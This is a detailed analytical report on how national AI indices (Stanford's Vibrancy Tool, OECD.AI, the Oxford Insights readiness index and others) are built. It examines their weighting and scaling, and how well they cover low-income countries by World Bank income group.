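# How national AI indices cover low-income countries: Stanford's AI Vibrancy Tool, the OECD AI Policy Observatory and the Oxford Insights readiness index

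## What the three tools measure

A national AI index compares countries on artificial intelligence, usually by giving each a single score and ranking them. Governments set targets by these rankings, and newspapers report who has risen or fallen. In 2017 the computer scientist Yoav Shoham called for a factual, many-sided index of AI progress. By September 2025, *The State of the Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) described nine such projects and left out many smaller ones. This report covers Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, the AI Policy Observatory of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and the Government AI Readiness Index from the firm Oxford Insights. The three measure different things, and only two began as rankings, although people often cite them side by side as if they measured the same thing.

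### Who makes them, and for whom

Shoham's proposal grew into the AI Index, a Stanford project that issued its first annual report in late 2017 and now belongs to the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The project compares countries with its Vibrancy Tool. Earlier versions existed, but the tool took its present shape in November 2024, when *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej et al., 2024) presented an interactive website with 36 countries and 42 indicators. An indicator is one measure, such as the number of AI patents granted. Indicators are grouped by theme into pillars, of which the 2024 version had eight. The Stanford team define "vibrancy" as the level of activity, development and impact of AI technologies in a country. They built the tool for policymakers, business, researchers and the general public, and its distinctive feature is that users can adjust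 the ranking. The site opens with Stanford's default weights, but a user who thinks research matters more and law matters less can move the sliders and get a different order. Switching from totals to figures per head also changes the order, moving small countries such as Singapore up the list.

The latest release, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025), dates from 24 November 2025. It extended the data to 2024 and shortened the list of indicators. The Indian exam-preparation site AffairsCloud lists seven pillars, with "Talent" added and "Education" and "Diversity" no longer separate. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) promised a further update by the end of 2026, but in early December Stanford's publication page still showed the November 2025 release. The introduction on Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* page describes 42 indicators and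 data for 2017 to 2023, so anyone quoting it should check which release the numbers belong to.

The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation whose members are mostly high-income countries. It opened its AI Policy Observatory (the website OECD.AI) in 2020, a year after adopting a set of AI principles. The core of the site is a database, *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* (2025), which holds policies and initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. Official contact points and OECD experts update it, and each entry shows who submitted or changed it and when. The site also has live data charts and, as the menu on OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* page shows, a monitor of AI incidents, a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI and a policy toolkit. It is intended for officials who want to know what other governments have tried. For years it had no score or ranking, as the Stanford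 team pointed out in 2024 when they compared their own tool with its rivals. On 19 February 2026 the OECD launched the OECD.AI Index, which, according to the OECD (2026), lets governments measure national AI capabilities and their progress in carrying out its AI recommendation. The index is separate from the policy database, so a citation of "the OECD Observatory" should specify which one it means.

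Oxford Insights is a consultancy and not part of the University of Oxford, though headlines such as CADE's *Oxford’s Government AI Readiness Index 2025 released* can suggest otherwise. The university does have a link to the OECD's new index, since the OECD's *AI Index* page lists the dean of Oxford's business school as a co-chair of the expert group behind it. Oxford Insights makes its money by advising governments, and its past projects include work for Bulgaria and Kenya, two of the countries it ranks, though this is not evidence that its scores are biased.

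Oxford Insights dates its first readiness index to 2017, and in *AI Readiness Index 2019* (2019) it called that edition the first of its kind in the world. Until 2024 the index measured how ready a government was to use AI to deliver public services. For the eighth edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2025) adopted a wider question: "To what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public?" They also rebuilt the framework, from three pillars and about 40 indicators to six pillars and 69 indicators, and scored 195 countries. The new index is meant for governments that want recommendations as well as a rank.

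The firm published this eighth edition in December 2025 and replaced it with a second version in January 2026. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) used the December version and reported China in sixth place with 75.55 points. In the January version, China is eighth. Both versions are called "the 2025 index", so a citation needs the month to show which one it means. The firm invited governments to send in evidence in August 2026, but its website still listed the 2025 index as the newest in late October. The last edition came out in December, so a 2026 edition could appear at any time.

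### How a composite index works

The Stanford ranking, the Oxford Insights index and the OECD.AI Index are all composite indices: each combines many separate measures into a single score. Stanford's published formulas make the procedure easy to follow. It begins with scaling, because nobody can add patents to megabits per second. Stanford uses min–max normalisation, which gives the lowest country on each indicator 0 and the highest 100 and places the rest in proportion between them:

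scaled value = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

A pillar's score is then the weighted average of its scaled indicators, and the country's total is the weighted average of its pillar scores. In an invented example, an index with two pillars covers three countries. The infrastructure pillar contains internet speed (weight 6) and the number of supercomputers (weight 2). The policy pillar's only indicator is whether the government has published a national AI strategy, a plan for developing, using and governing AI.

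| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet speed in Mbps (scaled) | 20 (0) | 120 (50) | 220 (100) |
| Supercomputers (scaled) | 0 (0) | 1 (10) | 10 (100) |
| National AI strategy (scaled) | yes (100) | yes (100) | no (0) |
| Infrastructure pillar | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| Policy pillar | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Total, if infrastructure weighs 3 and policy 1 | 25 | 55 | 75 |
| Total, if both pillars weigh the same | 50 | 70 | 50 |

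Country B's infrastructure score of 40 is (6 × 50 + 2 × 10) ÷ 8, and its overall score of 55 is (3 × 40 + 1 × 100) ÷ 4. Country C leads by a wide margin under the first set of weights, but under equal weights B ranks above C and C ties with A, although nothing in any of the countries has changed.

So a ranking depends on somebody's judgement about weights. At Stanford, four senior members of the AI Index team each proposed weights, and the team took the median. They thought education and responsible AI were important, but gave them less weight because the data covered some countries much better than others. Oxford Insights, as Puerta Pereira describes its 2024 edition, averaged indicators into dimensions, dimensions into pillars, and pillars into the total. This gave indicators unequal weights. A national AI strategy was the only indicator in the "Vision" dimension, one of four dimensions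 in one of three pillars, so it was worth up to 8.3 points out of 100. The number of AI "unicorns" (private start-ups worth over a billion dollars) shared its dimension with four other indicators and was worth at most 2.2. A poor country could therefore raise its score far more cheaply by publishing a strategy than by developing unicorns.

Min–max scaling also makes a country's score depend on which other countries the index covers, because the scale runs from the lowest country in the set to the highest. If the invented index leaves out Country A for lack of data, B becomes the lowest on both infrastructure indicators. Its infrastructure score falls from 40 to 0, and its total on the first set of weights falls from 55 to 25, even though its own data have not changed. A score of 0 means last among the countries covered, and a country with that score may still have a good deal of what the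 indicator measures. At the top, a leader far ahead of the rest pushes the other countries' scores down. In Stanford's ranking for 2023, the United States scored 70.06, China 40.17 and the United Kingdom, in third place, 27.21.

Scores from different editions are therefore seldom comparable. Stanford's November 2024 release ranked India fourth for 2023, but AffairsCloud's report on the 2025 release gives India's 2023 rank as seventh, before a rise to third. Presumably Stanford recalculated the earlier year with its revised indicators. China rose from 23rd to 8th between the 2024 and 2025 editions of the Oxford Insights index. Iida and colleagues attribute the rise to growing evidence of China's abilities, but they changed the index's question, its pillars and most of its indicators in the same year, and the rank alone can't show how much of the rise came from that evidence and how much from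 the new method.

### Adoption, diffusion, readiness and vibrancy

AI adoption is the actual use of AI by people, firms or governments. It can be measured, for example, as the percentage of adults or companies that use AI. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, reports from OECD data that 36.8 percent of individuals in OECD countries used generative AI tools (programs such as ChatGPT that produce text or images) in 2025. AI diffusion is the spread of that use over time, across and within countries. The same data suggest that diffusion is far from complete within rich countries, since over 75 percent of students aged 16 and above had used the tools but only 14 percent of people aged 55 to 75 had.

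AI readiness refers to the conditions thought to let a government or an economy use AI well, whether or not it does so yet. A government may have a strategy, a data-protection law and an ethics code but use hardly any AI. Use can also outpace readiness. The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?* surveyed 60 economies and found AI in use in governments at all income levels, but often informally and for individual tasks, with access running ahead of official guidance. A civil servant who drafts letters with a chatbot that no policy mentions adds to adoption but not to a readiness score. Vibrancy, Stanford's term, is mostly about producing AI, which includes writing papers, founding AI companies and training models. A country can use a great deal of imported AI without doing any of these.

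None of the three tools mainly measures adoption, and Stanford's is the clearest example. Of the 42 indicators in its 2024 version, 13 cover research and development, 10 the economy, 6 papers on responsible AI at academic conferences, 4 infrastructure, 3 policy, 3 public opinion, 2 education and 1 diversity. No indicator counts users. The closest are in the economy pillar, such as the share of job advertisements that ask for AI skills, but these measure employers' demand for AI workers, which is at best a sign of use.

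The Stanford team considered including the percentage of businesses that use AI but left it out because the surveys covered too few countries. The team wanted indicators available for as many countries and years as possible. This was a sensible rule for a ranking, but it excluded the only candidate measure of firms' actual use of AI. The Vibrancy Tool covers only a few dozen countries, most of them with well-funded statistical offices. If the surveys covered too few countries even in that group, they probably don't exist for most low-income countries.

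Oxford Insights comes somewhat closer to measuring AI use. Its 2024 edition included a few indicators with "adoption" in their names, among them the adoption of AI for innovation, and the 2025 edition has pillars called "Public Sector Adoption" and "Development and Diffusion". These measure adoption less directly than their names suggest. Under public sector adoption, Iida and colleagues look at whether digital policy encourages officials to test AI, and they treat a government's capacity for online services as a sign that it can scale up what works. A country with excellent online tax filing would do well on that test before any department had installed an AI system. Much of the rest of the index is even more general, and Puerta Pereira lists its reliance on broad indicators, rather than AI-specific ones, as its main limitation. An entry in the OECD's policy database records that a government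 has announced or begun an initiative. The OECD does publish figures on use, including the 36.8 percent above, but they come from its separate database on access to and use of information technology.

Some sources still associate the Stanford and Oxford Insights indices with AI adoption. Stanford HAI announced its 2024 results in English under a headline about a "Global AI Ranking", but the title of the Portuguese version, *Estados Unidos, China e Reino Unido lideram o ranking mundial de adoção*, called the same list a world ranking of adoption. The Digital Government Hub, an online library for officials, correctly introduces Oxford Insights' *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (2023) as an assessment of preparedness, but then adds that it identifies "leaders and laggards in AI adoption". Puerta Pereira's survey lists both indices under a heading that joins development to adoption. A reader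 who takes these labels at face value will conclude that people in low-ranked countries don't use AI, but neither index contains evidence for that.

### Which countries count as low-income

The World Bank's classification is the usual way to sort countries by wealth. Every 1 July the Bank places economies in four income groups according to gross national income per person in the previous calendar year, converted into US dollars by a method that smooths out swings in exchange rates. A country's group determines, among other things, whether it can get cheap loans. Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) gives the current thresholds, which apply until the end of June 2027. The previous year's thresholds come from the World Bank.

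| Income group | From July 2026 (income per person in 2025) | July 2025 to June 2026 (income per person in 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $1,175 or less | $1,135 or less |
| Lower-middle | $1,176 to $4,635 | $1,136 to $4,495 |
| Upper-middle | $4,636 to $14,375 | $4,496 to $13,935 |
| High | more than $14,375 | more than $13,935 |

The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) reports that 11 percent of the 218 economies classified are now low-income, down from 30 percent in 1987. India, Kenya and Nigeria are in the lower-middle group. India's third place in Stanford's tool therefore doesn't prove that low-income countries can lead in AI. India is in a different income group from Chad or Malawi, and with well over a billion people, its totals are bound to be large.

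Countries also change groups, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with growth. In July 2026 five economies, including Viet Nam and the Philippines, moved from lower-middle to upper-middle income. Togo was the only one to leave the low-income group, mainly because a census had cut its estimated population by 11.7 percent, which raised its income per person. The Bank leaves some countries temporarily unclassified when it lacks the figures, as it did with Ethiopia for 2024 and Venezuela for 2021 to 2024. Two correct counts of an index's coverage by income group may therefore disagree if they use classifications from different years, so each count has to state its year.

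A claim that Togo is "behind" Ghana in AI could refer to use, capacity, policy or preparedness. Stanford's tool is designed to compare capacity to produce AI among the countries it includes. The OECD database shows which policies each government has reported, and the Oxford Insights index estimates how prepared each government is. None of the three can settle a claim about how many people and firms use AI.

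## Counting the countries each index covers

Sorting each index's countries by World Bank income group and region is a better guide to its coverage than the total number of countries, because an index of 69 countries can still leave out nearly every poor one. Stanford's tool includes none of the world's 25 low-income economies. The OECD's policy database had two at the end of 2024 and has gained at least one since. Oxford Insights scores so many countries that it almost certainly includes most of the 25.

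### How to make the count

1. Get the names of the countries in the edition in question, and note its date.
2. Strike out entries that are not countries. The OECD's list, for instance, includes the African Union and the European Union.
3. Give each country its standard three-letter code, such as RWA for Rwanda.
4. Use the code to look up the country's income group and region, taking every group from the same year's World Bank list.
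5. Count the countries in each group and divide by the number of economies the World Bank places in that group.

The codes matter because matching by name is most likely to go wrong among the poorest countries. "Korea" in the OECD's list is South Korea, but a careless match could pair it with the World Bank's "Korea, Dem. People's Rep.", which is low-income. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, Guinea-Bissau and Niger are low-income, while the similarly named Republic of the Congo, Guinea and Nigeria are lower-middle-income. *Government AI Readiness Analysis*, a website that sorts Oxford Insights' scores by income group, uses the codes to match countries.

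The count below uses the World Bank's income groups for July 2026, worked out from the previous year's list. In July 2025 the World Bank had 25 low-income, 50 lower-middle-income, 54 upper-middle-income and 87 high-income economies, with Ethiopia and Venezuela unclassified. The World Bank reported that in July 2026 Togo moved up to the lower-middle group, and Jordan, Micronesia, the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Viet Nam moved up to the upper-middle group. According to Jordan News' *World Bank Upgrades Jordan to Upper-Middle-Income Country Status* (2026), Ethiopia is now classified as low-income and Venezuela as lower-middle-income. The July 2026 list therefore has 25 low-income, 47 lower-middle-income, 59 upper-middle-income and 87 high-income economies, which add up to the Bank's total of 218.

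Of the 25 low-income economies, 21 are in Sub-Saharan Africa. The other four are Afghanistan, North Korea, Syria and Yemen.

### The result

The Stanford names come from the list of 36 countries that Fattorini and colleagues published in November 2024. Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2026 Annual Report* (2026) still gave 36 countries in April 2026, although a later release could have swapped one country for another. The OECD names come from the database's page, *National AI policies & strategies* (2021), as it stood on 27 December 2024. Each percentage is the share of the World Bank's economies in that row that the source includes.

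| | World Bank list, July 2026 | Stanford Vibrancy Tool, November 2024 list | OECD policy database, December 2024 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All economies** | 218 | 36 (17%) | 69 (32%) |
| **By income group** | | | |
| Low | 25 | 0 (0%) | 2 (8%) |
| Lower-middle | 47 | 1 (2%) | 7 (15%) |
| Upper-middle | 59 | 6 (10%) | 16 (27%) |
| High | 87 | 29 (33%) | 44 (51%) |
| **By region** | | | |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (13%) |
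| South Asia | 6 | 1 (17%) | 1 (17%) |
| Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan | 23 | 3 (13%) | 7 (30%) |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 42 | 2 (5%) | 8 (19%) |
| East Asia and Pacific | 38 | 7 (18%) | 9 (24%) |
| Europe and Central Asia | 58 | 20 (34%) | 36 (62%) |
| North America | 3 | 2 (67%) | 2 (67%) |

Stanford's AI Vibrancy Tool covers one lower-middle-income country, India, and six upper-middle-income countries: Brazil, China, Malaysia, Mexico, South Africa and Turkey. The OECD AI Policy Observatory covers two low-income countries, Rwanda and Uganda, and seven lower-middle-income countries: Egypt, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Tunisia and Uzbekistan.

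In both sources, the share of economies covered rises with each income group, and more steeply than the table shows. The World Bank classifies territories as well as states, and 23 of its 87 high-income economies are places such as Bermuda, Guam and Hong Kong that are not UN members. Neither source includes any of them. Among the 64 high-income economies that are UN members, Stanford's tool includes 45 percent and the OECD's database 69 percent. All 25 low-income economies are UN members, so their figures stay at 0 and 8 percent.

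Two of the 69 countries in the OECD database are low-income. They make up 3 percent of the database but 8 percent of the 25 low-income countries. Both percentages are correct, so a writer could choose the smaller or the larger. The 8 percent figure is the relevant one for deciding whether the database can support a claim about low-income countries, because it measures the share of them that the database includes.

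Regional counts tend to suggest better coverage than income counts do. The only Sub-Saharan African country in Stanford's tool is South Africa, which is upper-middle-income. Of the six in the OECD's database, Rwanda and Uganda are low-income, Kenya and Nigeria are lower-middle-income, and Mauritius and South Africa are upper-middle-income. The regional groupings can also mislead. The World Bank groups Egypt, Morocco and Tunisia with the Middle East, so the OECD database covers nine African countries but only six in Sub-Saharan Africa. Malta, an EU member, is also grouped with the Middle East.

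Stanford's list looks much broader when measured by population instead of number of countries. Its 36 countries hold more than half of the world's people, with about 1.4 billion each in India and China out of a little over 8 billion worldwide. India is the only lower-middle-income country on the list, but it has about half of that group's population, so the tool covers about half of the group's people and only 2 percent of its countries. The tool's low-income share is zero on either measure. Population shares are useful for showing how many of the world's people live in the countries an index compares, but they obscure the absence of the other 46 lower-middle-income countries.

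### Bringing the lists up to date

The OECD's list changes fastest. *Initiatives by 62 Governments According to the OECD.AI Website*, an earlier tabulation of the same database, names Rwanda and Uganda among seven countries whose information arrived after data collection had ended. A count based on that tabulation would have included no low-income countries.

The number of countries was still 69 in March 2025. *Introducing GAIIN* explains that the OECD replaced the database later that year with its Policy Navigator, which has over 1,300 initiatives. The Navigator's total of more than 80 includes organisations and the old total did not, so the number of countries has probably risen by less than the totals imply. Benin and Ethiopia are certain additions. Benin, which is lower-middle-income, was absent in December 2024 and now has its own page, and the entry for Ethiopia's *National Artificial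 Intelligence Policy* (2026) dates from 23 April 2026. If Rwanda and Uganda are still there, the database now has at least three low-income countries out of 25. Ethiopia has about 130 million people, and Rwanda and Uganda together have around 65 million, so adding Ethiopia roughly tripled the number of people in low-income countries that the database includes.

The 2025 Oxford Insights index covers 195 countries and the United Nations has 193 members, so the index can leave out few states unless it counts territories in their place. Most of the 25 low-income economies are therefore almost certainly in it. The total doesn't show whether a particular country is included, since an index could leave out North Korea and add Taiwan without changing its size. Confirming that Eritrea or South Sudan is included requires checking the list of countries.

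Other descriptions of the same index give different totals. For the 2024 edition, Puerta Pereira's survey gives 193 countries in its overview table and 188 in its text. *Government AI Readiness Analysis* gives 193 for the 2025 edition, but it also calls that edition the seventh and describes three pillars. Both details fit the 2024 edition, so the 193 was probably carried over from that edition too.

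### How many countries the other indices include

The figures below cover several other indices that appear in the same comparisons. They come from Puerta Pereira's survey, except for the WITSA and AGILE totals, which come from the publishers of those indices. A dash means that the number of low-income countries covered can't be determined from the total alone.

| Index and publisher | Edition or latest update | Countries | Low-income countries |
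|---|---|---|---|
| AI Preparedness Index, International Monetary Fund (IMF) | 2023 | 174 | – |
| Global Index on Responsible AI, Global Center on AI Governance | 2024 | 138 | – |
| Global AI Index, WITSA | 2026 | 105 scored, 23 more tracked | – |
| Global AI Index, Tortoise Media | 2024 | 83 | – |
| AI and Democratic Values Index, Center for AI and Digital Policy | 2025 | 80 | – |
| AGILE Index, Chinese research institutes | 2025 | 40 | 0 |
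| Latin American AI Index, CENIA and a UN commission | 2024 | 19 | 0 |

Tortoise Media, a British news company, and WITSA, an alliance of technology-industry associations from many countries, each publish a "Global AI Index". Tortoise's covers 83 countries, and WITSA's covers a different number.

The Latin American index covers no low-income countries because no economy in Latin America or the Caribbean is currently low-income. Even Haiti is in the lower-middle-income group.

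The AGILE Index, which scores 40 countries on AI governance, covers no low-income countries. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, describe the countries as spread "across income levels", but they divide the whole set into a high-income group and a group that combines upper-middle and lower-middle income. On average, the high-income group scored far higher on AI development, 48 against 24, while the middle-income group scored slightly higher on governance environment, 72 against 71. They also report that all 40 countries have published national AI strategies, so the index includes no government without one.

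The IMF's index covers 174 countries and the Global Index on Responsible AI covers 138, so both could include many poor countries. Only their country lists can show whether low-income countries are missing or well represented. Tortoise's index covers 83 countries, fewer than there are high-income countries.

Most of these totals have changed. The AGILE Index grew from 14 countries in its first edition to 40 in its second. According to CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, the AI and Democratic Values Index grew from 30 countries to 50 in 2021, 75 in 2022 and 80 in 2023. When an index adds countries, a country can fall ten places because ten higher-scoring countries joined. Zeng and colleagues avoid this problem when comparing the two editions of the AGILE Index by ranking only the 14 countries that appear in both.

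### Where counts go wrong

Counts can change depending on which year's World Bank income groups are used. With the July 2025 groups, the OECD's December 2024 list has eight lower-middle-income countries and 15 upper-middle-income countries. With the July 2026 groups, it has seven and 16, because Viet Nam moved up. Togo's move doesn't affect the OECD or Stanford columns, because neither list includes Togo, but it does change the number of low-income countries that an index could have included.

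An outdated list can still have the right number of low-income countries. The group had 25 members in July 2025 and has 25 now, because Ethiopia joined as Togo left. ACPE, an American body that accredits pharmacy education, has a table headed "World Bank List of Economies July 2026" that still lists Togo as low-income and Viet Nam as lower-middle, and gives Ethiopia no group. Someone who relied on that table would get the right total but wrongly include Togo and leave out Ethiopia. These two countries are quick to check in any list presented as current.

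Unclassified economies cause a different error. When Ethiopia's policy entered the OECD database in April 2026, the World Bank had not assigned the country to an income group, so a spreadsheet that sorts countries into the four groups would have dropped it without warning. On 1 July the Bank classified Ethiopia as low-income, and the number of low-income countries in the database rose by one although nothing was added that day. The safest course is to give unclassified countries their own row. For comparisons over several years, applying one year's groups to every edition also helps, because a change in the count then reflects a change in the index, although some countries will appear in a group they did not belong to at the time.

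Different counting rules can also produce different totals for the same source. In November 2024 the Stanford team's comparison of AI indices listed 60 countries for the OECD Observatory. A month later the total on the OECD's own page was 69. Puerta Pereira gives 127 countries for Stanford's annual AI Index Report and 36 for its Vibrancy Tool. Both come from the same project, so a writer citing the Vibrancy Tool's ranking can easily give the wrong figure of 127. The annual report draws on many separate data sets, and a country that appears in one may not appear in the others.

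The hardest problem is deciding what counts as "covered". A country can be in the OECD's database with a single entry. The page *AI initiatives from Benin* lists one, a strategy for AI and big data that the government adopted in January 2023, while the database averages around 16 initiatives per jurisdiction or organisation. The earlier tabulation of 62 governments excluded initiatives that were blank or that appeared twice under the same country.

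Counting an organisation's entry as coverage of its members would be an even looser use of the word. The OECD's list included the African Union in December 2024, but that entry did not give the database any record of policy in Chad or Burundi.

WITSA (2026) announced its index as a diagnosis of 128 economies. It scored 105 of them and tracked the other 23 without giving them an overall score. On the pillar that measures the formation of AI companies and the capital behind them, 103 economies have a score. The right count is therefore 128 for a claim about presence in the index, 105 for one about overall rank and 103 for one about start-ups.

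Stanford's tool and the Oxford Insights index avoid that ambiguity because every country they include gets a full score. They do this partly by estimating missing data, so two countries that count equally toward the total may have scores based on very different amounts of evidence.

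## How Stanford's tool arrives at its 36 countries

Stanford's list consists of 30 countries with enough data to rank and six that the team chose to include anyway. An appendix to the 2024 method paper by Fattorini and colleagues gives the rule. A country qualifies if it has real data on at least 70 percent of the tool's 42 indicators, or about 30 a year, averaged over the latest three years (2021 to 2023 for that edition). The rule doesn't mention income, but no low-income country is on the list.

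### The six exceptions

Estonia, Malaysia, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey all fell short of 70 percent coverage. The table gives the number of indicators for which each country had data, calculated from the percentages in the paper's coverage table.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Three-year average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 29 | 29 | 28 | 68% |
| Malaysia | 29 | 29 | 28 | 68% |
| Mexico | 29 | 29 | 28 | 68% |
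| Russia | 29 | 33 | 23 | 67% |
| Saudi Arabia | 30 | 31 | 24 | 67% |
| Turkey | 26 | 26 | 25 | 61% |

The Stanford team kept these six countries for their "strategic importance", which they explain as geopolitical influence, economic impact or contributions to global trends. They don't say which reason applies to which country, and they advise users to interpret the results for all six with caution.

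Estonia, Malaysia and Mexico would have passed with one more indicator a year, while Turkey needed four more. Saudi Arabia met the threshold in 2021 and 2022 but lost seven indicators in 2023, and Russia lost ten. Two of the 36 countries had no investment data in 2023, which removed five indicators. These were presumably Russia and Saudi Arabia, since no other country's coverage fell by that much. Russia's 2023 score therefore contains less real data than Turkey's, although Turkey has the lowest average coverage.

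Three of the exceptions are high-income countries and three are upper-middle-income. Without them the tool would cover 30 countries, and only Brazil, China, India and South Africa would be from outside the high-income group. The exceptions made the list more varied by income, but none came from below the upper-middle group. The team could have made a similar case for Indonesia or Nigeria, two of the most populous countries. The paper's coverage table lists only the 36 included countries, so readers cannot tell from it how many indicators short of the threshold Nigeria was.

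### Where the 42 indicators come from

Some of Stanford's sources are records that could include any country, such as research papers, which list their authors' addresses, and the patents that patent offices grant and publish. Others are the records of a company whose customers are concentrated in certain countries, or short lists of leading examples, such as the 500 most powerful supercomputers. The last column of the table gives the share of the 36 countries that had data in 2023.

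| Source | What it supplies | Indicators | Countries with data, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington | AI papers, citations and patents | 5 | 97–100% |
| Stanford's own count of conference papers | Papers on responsible AI at six conferences | 6 | 100% |
| Stanford's own searches | AI strategies, AI laws, mentions of AI in parliament | 3 | 89–100% |
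| GitHub, a site where programmers share code | AI projects and their popularity | 2 | 100% |
| BACI, a database of world trade | Exports of semiconductor parts | 1 | none (97% in 2022) |
| Ookla, an internet-testing company | Median download speed | 1 | 97% |
| Epoch AI, a research group | Notable AI models, and the balance between universities and companies in making them | 2 | 100% and 33% |
| Quid, a data company | Investment in AI companies (5) and social media posts about AI (3) | 8 | 94% and 100% |
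| Studyportals, a directory of degree courses | AI degrees taught in English | 2 | 92–94% |
| Top500, a list of supercomputers | Number of machines and their combined power | 2 | 75% |
| LinkedIn | AI skills, hiring, migration and gender balance | 5 | 67–69% |
| Ecosystem Graphs, a catalogue of foundation models | Foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) and the data and applications linked to them | 4 | 36–42% |
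| Lightcast, which collects job advertisements | Share of advertisements that ask for AI skills | 1 | 39% |

These shares describe only countries that Stanford had already selected for good data. Even among these 36 countries, LinkedIn's figures were missing for 11 and Lightcast's for 22, although Lightcast collects job advertisements from more than 51,000 websites. Coverage in the rest of the world is probably lower. LinkedIn's figures also describe only its members, and Fattorini and colleagues warn that a country's concentration of AI talent may partly reflect how many people there use the site.

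The education pillar counts only degrees taught in English, so a French-speaking country such as Chad would score poorly on it however many AI courses its universities offered in French. The Stanford team acknowledge this bias and worry about the same problem in the foundation-model catalogue, which draws mostly on English-language sources.

### A country that misses by one indicator

A poor country could have complete data from every source that records the whole world and still fail the 70 percent test. Suppose a country has papers, patents, code projects, laws, trade figures and internet speeds on record. Quid follows its start-ups and Studyportals lists its degrees. But LinkedIn and Lightcast publish nothing on it, it has no supercomputer on the Top500 list, and it has never produced a notable model or a foundation model. Its missing indicators are:

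- five from LinkedIn
- one from Lightcast
- two on supercomputers
- four on foundation models
- the balance between universities and companies, which nobody can calculate for a country with no notable models

The country therefore lacks 13 of the 42 indicators. It has 29, or 69 percent, which is too few to qualify. In 2023 it would have only 28, because no country had figures for semiconductor exports that year. Its record would be 29, 29 and 28, the same as those of Estonia, Malaysia and Mexico, which were included as exceptions.

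Either of two changes would qualify the country for inclusion, though neither has much to do with its overall strength in AI. A single supercomputer on the Top500 list would give it data on both the number of machines and their power, raising its total to 31 indicators in 2021 and 2022 and 30 in 2023. Its average would then be 73 percent, the same as that of Austria, Japan and Poland and the lowest of any country that passed without an exception. LinkedIn data would add five indicators, bringing the country to 34 out of 42, or 81 percent.

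The other change is to the list of indicators being counted. Stanford gives three of the 42 a weight of zero because so few countries have data on them: job advertisements, the balance between universities and companies, and the share of foundation models that are openly available. These three do not affect any country's score, but the coverage percentages include them. If Stanford had applied the rule only to the other 39, the example country would have passed, with data on 29 of them (74 percent) in 2021 and 2022 and 28 (72 percent) in 2023.

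### Whether having none counts as missing

A country with no supercomputers has a known value of zero for that indicator, but Fattorini and colleagues don't say whether they count such zeros as data or as missing. Their coverage tables suggest that the treatment varies by indicator.

Notable models have 100 percent coverage every year, but most of the 36 countries can't have produced one in 2023. Only 12 have a figure for the balance between universities and companies, which any country with a notable model should have. So Stanford evidently enters a zero for countries without one. It must do the same for conference papers, and for money raised when AI companies list on a stock exchange, since it is hard to believe that 34 countries had such a listing in one year.

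For foundation models, by contrast, coverage was 6 percent (two countries) in 2019 and 42 percent (15 countries) in 2023. These look like the numbers of countries that had made one. For supercomputers, coverage was 75 percent, or 27 countries. The Top500 list is public and gives the country of every machine, so the nine countries without data most likely had no machine on it. In 2023, 15 countries had a figure for foundation models, but only 13 had one for the share that is openly available. Two countries with only closed models would account for the difference if their share, which should be zero, was left blank.

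This is an inference from percentages, and it matters especially for poor countries. If Stanford had entered zeros for supercomputers and foundation models, the example country would gain five indicators, reach 34 of 42 and easily clear the 70 percent threshold. The rule would then mostly test whether data exist. As it stands, it also tests whether a country has the things the indicators count, which is hardest for countries with little AI industry to satisfy.

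### How the score handles gaps

Countries that are included still have gaps in their data. Stanford fills each gap with the median, the middle value among the countries that have data on that indicator in that year. If no country has data, as with semiconductor exports in 2023, the team drop the indicator and share its weight among the others. Fattorini and colleagues prefer this simple method to more complex imputation, which they think could introduce its own biases. Another common approach is to use the average of similar countries. The team suggest that a future version of the tool could let users see how different methods change the ranking.

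The team also use the weights to limit the damage. Each pillar counts towards the total in proportion to its weight, and the eight weights add up to 35.

| Pillar | Weight | Share of total | Stanford's reason for the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 10 | 28.6% | none given |
| Economy | 8 | 22.9% | needs more indicators of AI adoption |
| Infrastructure | 6 | 17.1% | critical, but lacks data on such things as data centres |
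| Policy and governance | 4 | 11.4% | lacks measures such as government AI budgets |
| Responsible AI | 2 | 5.7% | may overlap with research |
| Education | 2 | 5.7% | biased towards English |
| Public opinion | 2 | 5.7% | less relevant than other pillars |
| Diversity | 1 | 2.9% | one indicator, with low coverage |

The lower weights reduce the effect of the missing data. The example country lacks 31 percent of the indicators, but only about 23 percent of its score comes from medians in a year such as 2022. For 2023 the share would be about 26 percent, if the weight of semiconductor exports passed to the rest of the infrastructure pillar.

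Stanford doesn't apply them evenly, though. The team cut the weights of four LinkedIn indicators because only 69 percent of countries had data, but kept weights of 9 and 10 out of 10 for the two supercomputer indicators, which had data for 75 percent. Those two indicators account for more than a third of the example country's estimated score. The team also gives different reasons for the low weight of the responsible AI pillar. In the main text the reason is limited international coverage, although the team's own table shows that all six of the pillar's indicators cover every country. In the appendix the reason is overlap with research.

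### Why a poor country's score would be too high

The median comes from a group in which 29 of 36 countries are high-income. If a low-income country were added with missing data, the Vibrancy Tool would fill each gap with the value of a typical rich or fairly rich country. The country's score would then include AI hiring, skills and perhaps supercomputers for which there was no evidence.

In the invented index from the first section, Country A had no supercomputers, B had one and C had ten. If A's zero counts as missing, A gets the median of B and C, which is 5.5. The scale then runs from 1 to 10, so A scores 50 on supercomputers and B scores 0, even though B has a supercomputer and A doesn't.

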